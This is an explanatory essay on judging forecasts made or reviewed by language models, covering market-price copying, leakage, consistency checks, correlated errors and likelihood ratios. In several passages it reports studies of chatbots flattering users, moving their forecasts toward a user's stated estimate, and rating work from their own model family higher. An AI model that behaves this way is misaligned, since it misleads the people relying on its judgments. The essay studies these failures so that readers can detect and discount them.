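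Copying the market price was a good strategy. When ForecastBench showed its basic models the price, their score on market questions rose from 51.5 to 68.1. Dominus calculates that they would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so their adjustments made the forecasts worse on average.

The more elaborate entries also often failed to beat the market. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which was needed because a few of the 527 would look good by luck. This comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, because the price in their prompts was ten days older. But even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than an entry that copied it.

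Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Dominus argues that they should be tested separately because other people had singled them out beforehand. Each beat the newer price by about 0.02 on the Brier scale. The superforecasters had seen market prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right".

A forecast can match the market price without being copied from it, because two good forecasters will often agree. Sometimes the system's explanation shows whether it copied the price. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on US interest-rate decisions and found that it did as well as the market but no better. The system's explanation for the April 2026 meeting included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

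A model told to avoid betting odds may still be influenced by odds it learned in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on the platform Manifold about whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023.

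Whether it matters that the model copied the market price depends on what Ann wants. If she only needs a good probability for the housing bill and a busy market has one, the copied price is enough. If she has already looked at the market and wants a second opinion, the copy adds nothing. She should look up the price herself and, if the model's number is within about a point of it, count the two as one source.

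### Leakage and differences in timing

Nobody knows yet whether the bill will pass, so the outcome can't leak into a forecast that a model makes today. Leakage is a danger when someone uses old questions to show how accurate a model is. The tests of hindsight showed that telling the model to ignore later events doesn't work well, and Paleka and colleagues describe some less obvious ways the answer can leak.

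The choice of question can reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026. If the model knows that it is 2025 and that the question has already resolved, it can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that the timing revealed the answer for at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another.

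Restricting a search to old pages doesn't fully hide later events. A search for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date had no special connection with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Websites also update pages without changing the publication date.

Stated knowledge cutoffs are unreliable too. GPT-4o's was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting between Biden and Xi that month. It might have guessed the date, because the press had discussed the visit in October. Paleka and colleagues still recommend leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the first test question, or using the model's release date instead.

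In a live comparison, the model should make its forecast on the same day as the person. If Ann made her forecast in March and the model makes one in June, after the committee has voted, the gap between them mostly reflects three months of news. If it is too late to forecast on the same day, Ann can update her forecast before comparing it with the model's.

### Showing the model the number first

If Ann mentions her 80% before the model answers, its forecast may move towards hers. The Pander Score experiments suggest this, since replies in them moved with the user's opinion. ForecastBench also shows that a number in the prompt can have a very strong effect, though that number was a market price, which deserves more weight than one person's estimate.

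Even a moderate shift toward Ann's forecast hides much of the disagreement. If the model moves a share *w* of the way from its own probability to hers, her penalty is (1 − *w*)² times what it should be. For example, if the model would have said 15% but moves halfway to Ann's 80% and says 47.5%, her penalty drops from 0.42 to 0.11, and she may conclude she was only somewhat too optimistic.

A forecaster can test whether a model's probability shifts toward an estimate it is shown. In some new conversations, she tells the model that a colleague estimates 80%, and in others that the colleague estimates 20%. If the model's answers follow the colleague's number, she should trust only the forecasts it makes without seeing an estimate. Showing the model her rationale can have the same effect, even if she leaves out her probability.

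Once she has recorded the model's probability, she can show it her forecast and ask what explains the difference. If the answer is that most bills die in committee, she can look that up. She may also find that the model's probability was based on a misreading of the resolution criteria, or that she has information the model couldn't access, such as a private promise from the committee's chair to hold a vote. If the model's estimate then rises to 60% without a new fact or argument, she should keep the original 15% for the comparison.

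### Consistency checks

Another way to test a forecast, even before the outcome is known, is to compare it with the same forecaster's answers to related questions. Suppose Ann says a bill has a 70% chance of passing and later, without looking at her first answer, says it has a 40% chance of not passing. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong.

The error would cost her money if she bet on her own numbers. At 70% she would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bill passes, and at 40% she would pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sold her both tickets would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whether or not the bill passed.

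Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this idea to measure how serious a contradiction is. They calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee against the forecaster under a standard set of betting rules. If the forecaster gives an event the probability *a* and its negation the probability *b*, the measure is

−2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

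The measure equals zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. A score of 0.01 or more counts as a failure, so Ann's answers of 70% and 40%, which score 0.011, narrowly fail. Answers of 95% and 15% also add up to 110% but score 0.030, because the same excess raises the score more near certainty.

Paleka and colleagues used ten such rules. One requires the same answer when the wording of a question changes but its meaning doesn't. Another concerns conditional probabilities, and it would expose the mistake in Ann's original forecast. To become law, the bill has to reach a final vote and then win it:

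chance of passing = chance of a final vote × chance of passing if there is a vote

Ann took her 80% from bills that had reached a vote, so it is the last term in this equation. If she thinks the bill has a 25% chance of reaching a vote, her own numbers imply a 20% chance that it passes. A model could find the contradiction with three short questions to her, even without any knowledge of housing policy.

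Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate, using models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview with different prompts. They asked each related question separately so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, the forecasters' overall inconsistency had a correlation of 0.85 with their Brier scores. On questions a model had written from news articles, the correlation was 0.49. The two figures use different measures of inconsistency, and each is based on only about a dozen combinations of model and prompt, so the lower one could be due to chance.

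Consistency between conditional probabilities had a correlation of over 0.9 with accuracy, while other checks showed little connection. This may be because some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question never violates the rule about negations, but fails the conditional rule, because the probability of both events happening should then be half of 50%, or 25%.

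These correlations are across forecasters, so they don't show how accurate a single forecast is. Passing a consistency check is weak evidence of accuracy, since an 80% chance that an event will happen and a 20% chance that it won't are consistent even if both are far from the truth.

Removing the contradictions doesn't necessarily help either. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers to make them consistent. The answers became more consistent on the rules the system targeted, but not on other rules, and the forecasts became no more accurate. Ann could make her numbers consistent by lowering her forecast to 20%, or by deciding that the bill is certain to reach a vote. To choose between these, she still has to find out what usually happens to bills in committee.

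## When several models agree

Suppose Ann publishes her 80% forecast for the housing bill in a newsletter and adds that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all rated it well reasoned. A reader could fairly count these as four votes in her favour if each model had a separate chance of detecting that her base rate is wrong for a bill in committee. But if all four missed the error for the same reason, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one model's approval.

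### Counting independent opinions

Take *n* models whose errors are all typically the same size, with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The average of their errors then has the variance

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The average of *m* models with independent errors would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent models would be as reliable as the *n* real ones:

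effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Five models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Correlation of errors | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

ρ is different from the rate at which models agree, because two judges may agree when both are right. If each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

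Estimating ρ therefore requires cases with known answers, such as the errors Ann planted in her test forecasts. Suppose two models each miss 9 of her 30 planted errors. If their misses were unrelated, about three would overlap. If seven overlap, the correlation is about 0.68, and asking both models is only slightly better than asking one.

### Measured correlations

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

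*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Its measure, CAPA, removes the agreement two models would reach by chance given their accuracy, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Neither measure is the ρ in the formula, but two studies estimated ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two replies. They compared three leading models from different companies with five small open models, each given two prompts.

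For forecasts, the best evidence comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which compared three older models on 568 resolved Metaculus questions.

| Evaluators | Task | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | Relation between sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | Better of two replies | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Better of two replies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
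| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The 0.77 correlation is too high for this purpose because it measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all forecasters on a question share the same outcome. If events have a true probability of 50% and two forecasters each miss it by about ten points, independently, their errors measured against outcomes of 1 or 0 would have a correlation of 0.96. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, while the models averaged 0.175. If the crowd's 0.084 was all unavoidable luck, the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' remaining errors. If luck played a smaller part, the correlation was higher. Three models would then count as between 1.2 and 1.5 independent ones.

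Agreement among models is some evidence that they are right. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 63% when at least one dissented. But nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together, yet these were wrong in 9% of unanimous cases. In some of those cases, people may also have disagreed about the pair of sentences.

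A higher effective number doesn't guarantee a better verdict. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models in the table reached 93.3% with an effective number of only 1.4.

### Why models make the same mistakes

One likely reason models agree is that developers train them on much the same public text. If most articles about a bill call it unstoppable, every model that was trained on those articles or finds them in a search may overrate the bill's chances.

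Preference training may also contribute to shared errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave small models questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated runs of the same model and 0.40 for different models. In one model whose developer had published a copy from each training stage, preference training raised the correlation between runs from 0.56 to 0.80.

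When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models on preferences, however, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The two findings may be compatible, because Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model, while most pairs in the other experiment were of different models. Preference training could make a model more likely to repeat its own mistakes without making it more like other models.

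One cause that Ann can control is her request. In Kohli's experiment, rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. But those prompts were neutral and didn't invite flattery. If Ann tells all four chatbots that she is proud of her forecast, the same remark may push all four ratings up. If each rating rises by two points, the average will be two points too high, however many models she asks. The effective number doesn't capture this error, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the correlation.

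### Models that judge their own family's work

Many people now have a chatbot draft their rationale and then ask the same chatbot, or a newer version, whether the reasoning is sound. This risks self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good work by others.

Shared errors can produce this bias even when the judge doesn't recognize the author. If a model wrongly estimates that four-fifths of bills pass, it may write that in a rationale and later approve the same claim when acting as a judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company.

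Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). This doesn't prove that the resemblance caused the higher marks.

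These were exam questions, and models could be less biased towards their own forecast rationales. Prophet Arena's judge, for example, did not rank its own reasoning highly. Using a judge from another company is still a sensible precaution, although the most strongly correlated pair on Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies.

Ann can test for self-preference by having two models each write a rationale for the same forecast and then rate both texts. Suppose model A rates its own text 1.5 points above B's, and B rates A's text 0.5 points above its own. Both rate A's text higher, but each model's comparison is one point more favourable to its own text than the other model's is. If this happens over many pairs of texts, self-preference is a likely explanation.

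### Averaging several forecasts

The simplest way to combine probabilities is to average them. For any set of forecasts on the same question,

average Brier score of the forecasts = Brier score of their average + variance of the forecasts

The averaged forecast therefore never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average. If two models give 60% and 80%, their average of 70% scores 0.01 better than the two models do on average, whatever the outcome. The averaged forecast can still score worse than the best individual forecast, and averaging gains nothing if every model gives 80%.

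In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It runs ten agents that search the news separately and each give a probability. They tested averaging these probabilities, along with several alternatives, on ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One of the ten forecasts, picked at random | 0.1182 |
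| Average of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor writes a new forecast without searching | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor searches, then revises if confident | 0.1125 |
| Average of the ten, moved away from 50% | 0.1076 |

Averaging the ten forecasts improved the score by 0.0042, which implies that they typically differed from their average by six or seven percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the first five forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues likewise found little benefit from averaging GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores for rationales.

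When models vote on which answer is right, the majority can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. But someone without an answer key wouldn't have known which model to trust.

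*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The median forecast of twelve models was statistically indistinguishable from the forecast of 925 people. The experiment covered only 31 questions, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

The biggest gain in the table came from moving the average away from 50%. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge too much, so they multiplied the log-odds by √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. This would make the bad forecast on Ann's bill worse. The correction helps only if the average is usually on the right side of 50%.

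A narrow spread of forecasts can also be a misleading sign of accuracy. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) tested this with several versions of Gemini that forecast financial returns. Wider disagreement was associated with larger errors in Gemini's forecasts, but almost as strongly with larger errors in a simple forecast of no change, so the spread mostly reflected how volatile each asset was.

### Supervisors and debates

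In *AIA Forecaster*, the supervisor model reads all ten agents' reasoning, lists the points on which they disagree, such as the right base rate, and runs new searches to settle them. It then outputs a revised probability and its confidence in the revision. The system uses the revised probability only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average.

Without the searches, the supervisor did worse than a plain average. According to Alur and colleagues, models asked to weigh a set of forecasts give outliers too much weight. Even with searches, the supervisor beat the average by only 0.0015. So if three chatbots disagree about Ann's bill, she probably shouldn't ask a fourth to pick the most convincing answer. She would do better to have it look up how many bills die in committee.

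In a debate, models read each other's forecasts and reasons before revising their own. Schneider and Schramm tested one round of this on 202 Metaculus questions in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025). They scored the forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| Group, with the same information for all | Before debate | After debate |
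|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three copies of one model | 0.525 | 0.545 |

The improvement for different models had a p-value of 0.017, but Schneider and Schramm ran four such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. A simple correction would raise the p-value to about 0.07. Using three different models instead of three copies of one model improved the forecasts slightly more (by 0.024) than the debate did (by 0.020).

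Debate may work better when each participant knows something the others don't. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents some shared documents and some that only it could see. On 375 Polymarket questions, their Brier score after debate was 0.178, compared with 0.193 when all three saw every document and 0.201 for a single agent. When the agents exchanged probabilities without reasons, the score was 0.211, so the benefit seems to depend on sharing what the private documents contained.

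The size of the benefit is uncertain. Over three runs, the same method averaged 0.189, only slightly better than the 0.193 with shared documents. Li and colleagues also tested their own version of the AIA design, which scored 0.247. They gave every method a fixed set of documents, which may explain the poor result if the supervisor's value comes from its searches.

Agreement after a debate is weak evidence, because the debate produces it. When all the agents had the same documents, the variance between their forecasts fell by about 90% after they read each other's reasons. A report that several models reached a consensus should also include the forecasts they made before the debate.

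### Making a second opinion more independent

Ann could give the models different evidence, such as voting records for one and news coverage for the other, then compare their forecasts before either sees the other's. A market price can also add information. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the AIA system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, so the system improved the market's forecast despite being less accurate on its own. On an easier set of questions, where the system was better than the market, adding the price didn't help. *TimeSeek* (2026) found only a modest correlation (0.19 to 0.41) between the size of models' errors and the size of the market's.

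The request to the next model should leave out the first evaluator's verdict, as well as Ann's name and her 80%. A message that begins "Claude thinks this is well reasoned, do you agree?" invites the model to repeat that verdict.

The models could use different methods, with one estimating the probability from past bills and another checking the rationale for errors. Different instructions may help even with a single model. When Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies roles such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation of their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, with no clear change in accuracy.

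Kohli estimates that ten people's answers were equivalent to four to six independent opinions, while nine models' answers were equivalent to about two. A person with a track record can therefore be a useful second opinion even if they are somewhat less accurate than a model. Suppose Ann has a forecast from a model that is typically ten points off. Averaging it with a forecast from an equally accurate model, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first model's, reduces the typical error to 8.9 points. Averaging it instead with a forecast from a colleague who is typically twelve points off, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the model's, reduces it to 8.5. The low correlation assumes that the colleague didn't get the number from a chatbot, so Ann should check that first.

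## How far a verdict should change your confidence

Ann tells her newsletter's readers that a chatbot called her 80% forecast for the housing bill well reasoned. To judge how much that should change their minds, they need to know how often the chatbot praises good forecasts and how often it praises bad ones, which newsletters don't usually report.

### Praise from a model that praises nearly everything

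Suppose two models review the same hundred forecasts, half of which are good, meaning that their reasoning contains no serious error. The first model, a flatterer, praises 90% of the good forecasts and 80% of the bad ones. The second, a fault-finder, criticises 90% of the bad forecasts and 80% of the good ones.

| Verdict | Good forecasts | Bad forecasts | Chance that the forecast is good |
|---|---|---|---|
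| Flatterer praises | 45 | 40 | 53% |
| Flatterer criticises | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Fault-finder praises | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Fault-finder criticises | 40 | 45 | 47% |

Before the review, each forecast had a 50% chance of being good. Praise from the flatterer raises that chance by 3 percentage points, while criticism lowers it by 17.

The likelihood ratio gives the same result for any starting point. It is the probability of the verdict if the forecast is good, divided by its probability if the forecast is bad:

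odds after the verdict = odds before × likelihood ratio

The flatterer's praise has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and its criticism has a ratio of 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. Doctors use the same arithmetic for medical tests, and *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* describes a positive result with a ratio below 2 as hardly informative.

Ann learns more from the flatterer's criticism than from its praise because she seldom gets criticism. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a blog post about car advertisements, explains the general rule that nobody should expect new information to shift their estimate in a particular direction on average. The flatterer praises 85 of every 100 forecasts, so praise can raise her confidence only slightly, and each of the 15 criticisms has to lower it by much more to balance the praise. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, similarly argues that in foreign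 policy, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

The effect reverses with the fault-finder, which usually criticizes, so its praise is stronger evidence than its criticism. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* shows the same reversal with two medical tests, each starting from a 50% chance of disease. One test detects 98% of cases but gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy people. A positive result raises the chance of disease to 83.1%, and a negative one lowers it to 2.4%. The other test detects 80% of cases and gives a false alarm for only 2% of healthy people. A positive result raises the chance to 97.6%, and a negative one lowers it to 16.9%.

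Your confidence after a verdict also depends on how many of the forecasts are good to begin with. If only 20% of the forecasts in a newsletter are good, the flatterer's praise raises the chance that a forecast is good to 22%, and its criticism lowers it to 11%. If 80% are good, praise raises the chance to 82% and criticism lowers it to 67%, so a criticised forecast is still more likely good than bad. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* warns doctors about rules of thumb that ignore this starting percentage.

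A reader also has to convert the chance that Ann's forecast is good into a chance that the bill passes. Suppose a reader would accept her 80% if her reasoning were sound and would otherwise say 20%. If the reader thinks her reasoning is equally likely to be sound or unsound, they start at 50%. The flatterer's praise raises this to 52%, and its criticism lowers it to 40%.

Tests with planted errors can show how often a real model praises good and bad work, but they need a large enough sample. With thirty forecasts of each kind, the measured gap between the flatterer's 90% and 80% praise rates would have a standard error of about nine points, so Ann couldn't tell the flatterer from a model that ignores quality. A hundred of each would cut the standard error to five points.

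### Knowing that a chatbot flatters

The arithmetic assumes that Ann knows how the model tends to respond. If she treats the model's agreement as independent evidence, a longer conversation can make her more confident without making her more accurate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves this for an ideal reasoner who doesn't realise that the chatbot picks its examples to fit the user's guess.

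They also tested it on 557 people, who had to discover a hidden rule about three numbers from examples that GPT-5.1 supplied. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all the numbers were even. If someone guessed "numbers that increase by two", an example like 8-10-12 would fit both the guess and the real rule, so it couldn't show that the guess was wrong. Only 5.9% of people found the rule with the ordinary chatbot, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses. The confidence results are less reliable, because 16% of people in the random group never gave a final rating, compared with 2% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

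Warning users that a chatbot may flatter them only partly protects them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated hundred-round conversations and counted how often an ideal reasoner became 99% sure of something false. This happened to trusting users more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them were at less risk, but some still became certain of something false. A chatbot that stated only true facts could also mislead them by choosing facts that suited their view.

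These are simulations, and Ann's question about a bill is much less open-ended than the conversations that prompted them. But if she asks a chatbot for evidence and gets five accurate articles about the bill's momentum, she should remember that it may have left out five about the crowded calendar.

### Turning a correlation into a chance

Many studies report a correlation instead of rates of praise. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, gives a formula, which he credits to Dunlap, for turning a correlation *r* into a chance:

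chance = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

This is the chance that a forecast with an above-median score also has above-median accuracy. It is also the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen forecasts is the more accurate one. The correlations in the table come from the IARPA tournament data on scoring rationales.

| Indicator | What it predicts | Correlation | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of a rationale | One forecast's accuracy | 0.07 | 52% |
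| Composite of patterns scored by GPT-4o | One forecast's accuracy | 0.19 | 56% |
| Composite averaged over a person's rationales | A forecaster's accuracy | 0.51 | 67% |
| Accuracy in the previous season | A forecaster's accuracy | 0.70 | 75% |

For comparison, the heights of fathers and sons had a correlation of 0.40 in Karl Pearson's 1896 data. At that correlation, if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's. A father's height therefore predicts his son's height better than the composite predicts the accuracy of a single forecast.

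The formula assumes that score and accuracy are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and the link between them is a straight line with evenly scattered exceptions. Measured in standard deviations from the average,

accuracy = *r* × score + √(1 − *r*²) × everything else

If we plot every forecast with its score on one axis and everything else that affects its accuracy on the other, the points spread evenly in all directions. The high-scoring half of the forecasts fills 180 degrees of the circle. The more accurate half also fills 180 degrees, and the two halves overlap by 90 degrees plus the angle whose sine is *r*, the correlation between score and accuracy. For a correlation of 0.19, that angle is 11 degrees, so 101/180, or 56%, of the high-scoring forecasts are also in the more accurate half.

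A forecaster's Brier loss relative to the crowd can be much larger than the gain, as in the example of Ann's 80% against the crowd's 60%, so the differences don't follow a bell curve. Karvetski and colleagues report that 48% of the tournament forecasts did worse than the crowd and 9% tied with it. The median difference was therefore zero, but some large losses pulled the average down to −0.04.

An extreme example shows how this can make the formula wrong. Suppose ten forecasts in a hundred are disasters, the other ninety differ only slightly in accuracy, and a judge gives the disasters very low scores but ranks the rest at random. The correlation between scores and accuracy could be close to 1, and the formula would then give a chance close to 100% that a forecast with an above-median score has above-median accuracy. But the top fifty scores would go to a random selection of the ninety ordinary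 forecasts, fifty of which have above-median accuracy, so the real chance is 50/90, or 56%.

The composite has a milder form of this problem because it is informative mostly about the worst forecasts. An above-median score may well mean less than 56%, while a very low score deserves more attention than the formula suggests. *A user friendly effect size* (2019) found that calculating a related measure from a correlation gives biased results when the data aren't normally distributed. The figures for forecasters are more reliable because averaging over many questions reduces the effect of large losses.

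### Reasons to give a verdict more or less weight

The best argument for giving a verdict more weight is that the 0.19 correlation is weak largely because of luck in the outcomes, as Karvetski and colleagues point out. Suppose luck accounts for 90% of the variation in Brier differences. Then even a judge who knew the true quality of every forecast would have a correlation of only √0.1, or about 0.32, with those differences. The composite's correlation with true quality would be 0.19/0.32, or about 0.6, and under the same normal assumption it would pick the better of two forecasts 70% of the time. Nobody has measured the share of luck in this data, so the 70% is only an illustration.

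The correlation of 0.19 may also be a slightly low estimate of the information in the patterns, since it rose to 0.22 when the researchers replaced their regression with a more flexible method.

A chatbot's rating of a single rationale may deserve less weight than these figures suggest, because they come from a composite fitted to thousands of resolved forecasts. If the chatbot's ratings resemble those of the tournament's human raters, 52% is a better guess than 56%. The composite may also have done well partly because the probability was one of its inputs.

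Ann needs a likelihood ratio only for verdicts that she has to take on trust. She can check some criticisms herself, such as the one about her base rate. Once she has confirmed the error, it no longer matters whether the model criticises 10% of forecasts or 90%.

### An author who cites a chatbot's praise

Ann's readers see the flattering chatbot's praise only because she chose to print it. Suppose she had asked it up to three times, stopping at the first compliment. If the replies were independent, a good forecast would have had a 99.9% chance of being praised and a bad forecast a 99.2% chance. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 1.007, and a reader who was 50% confident that the forecast was good should become only 50.2% confident.

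Different models' errors overlap heavily, so praise from four of them is weaker evidence than it would be if they erred independently. With independent errors, the four ratios of 1.125 would multiply to 1.6 and raise the chance to 62%.

In the advertising example, a reader who becomes more confident when Ann quotes a chatbot should become less confident when she doesn't. If every earlier issue of her newsletter quoted a compliment from the chatbot and this one doesn't, the chatbot may have disliked the forecast.

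Readers shouldn't decide whether to believe Ann's 80% based on the chatbot's praise. At most, the praise may include a claim worth checking. Readers should first ask for the resolution criteria, because a vague forecast can't be proved wrong. They should then ask for a blind forecast, which is a model's own probability from a conversation that never mentioned Ann's. The 15% in the earlier example would be far more informative than the praise.

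### An editor with a hundred forecasts

Suppose the editor of a forecasting magazine receives a hundred forecasts with rationales and has time to read only some of them. A model scores them all, and its scores correlate with accuracy at 0.19.

If she keeps the top fifty and the formula holds, about 28 of them will have above-median accuracy, compared with 25 if she chose at random. She will also reject 22 above-median forecasts. With scores as weak as the human ratings, she would keep 26 above-median forecasts and reject 24.

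Identifying the most accurate forecasts is harder still. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) extends the calculation to other cut-offs. At a correlation of 0.14, a forecast that scores in the top tenth has a 15% probability of being in the top tenth for accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. At 0.19, the same method gives about 17%. The editor's ten highest-scoring forecasts would therefore include one or two of the ten most accurate.

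The scores are more useful at the low end. In the tournament, the lowest-scoring ninth of forecasts trailed the crowd by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.04 for all forecasts. If the editor's contributors are similar, setting aside the eleven lowest-scoring forecasts would leave the rest trailing by about 0.03 on average. She can reasonably use the scores to choose which forecasts to read first or return with questions. She shouldn't reject a forecast on its score alone, because a low score may reflect a short or clumsy explanation of a sensible number.

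Before scoring anything, she should return forecasts that lack resolution criteria. After scoring the rest, she can get a blind forecast for each low scorer, which will show whether the probability is unusual or only the prose is poor. If she has track records for some contributors, she should use those to decide whom to publish regularly.

An uncalibrated chatbot would give her much less. The flattering one from the opening example would criticise only 15 of the hundred forecasts, 10 of them bad, and would praise the other 40 bad forecasts.

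### A choice between two forecasters

A reader choosing between two forecasters to follow would do better to start with their track records. The forecaster with the better previous season has a 75% chance of being the more accurate in the next one. Choosing by the composite gives a 67% chance of picking the more accurate forecaster, or 69% in the group used for the track-record figure, where the composite's correlation was 0.55.

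Those are averages over random pairs, and some pairs are much closer than others. Under the normal assumption, the chance for a given pair depends on how far apart the two people are.

| Gap between the two forecasters | Chance that the higher one is more accurate, by track record | By composite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 56% | 54% |
| 1 standard deviation | 76% | 68% |
| 2 standard deviations | 92% | 82% |

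If the two forecasters' records are almost equal, the reader should compare something else, such as how well each covers the relevant subject. If neither has a record, the reader can use the composite to choose, provided it covers at least ten rationales from each person. The reader has to follow somebody, so a 67% chance of choosing correctly is useful, even though it would be a poor reason to trust the chosen forecaster on any particular question.

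A chatbot's opinion of one sample from each forecaster doesn't qualify, because it is evidence about only two forecasts, and even the composite reaches only 56% on those.

### What a fair report of an evaluation discloses

A sentence such as "ChatGPT rated this forecast highly" leaves out most of what a reader needs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises reviewers to ask for details when a paper says only which model was used and for what task. It requires the exact model or tool version, the configuration and the date.

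Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed guidance in *LLJ Cards*, which lists 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge. They ask users to publish the final prompts, explain how they turned the model's output into a score, and disclose anything the analysis excluded. They also ask users to disclose the other models and prompts they tried, with the results if possible. Five items matter most for evaluating a forecast.

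| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model, version and date | Companies change models without notice, and a later date may mean the model knew more of the news |
| Full prompt, including memory and other settings | A request for encouragement and a request for errors produce different verdicts |
| Stated authorship | A model may rate "my forecast" higher than "a stranger's forecast" |
| Number of runs and the spread of verdicts | One reply may be an outlier |
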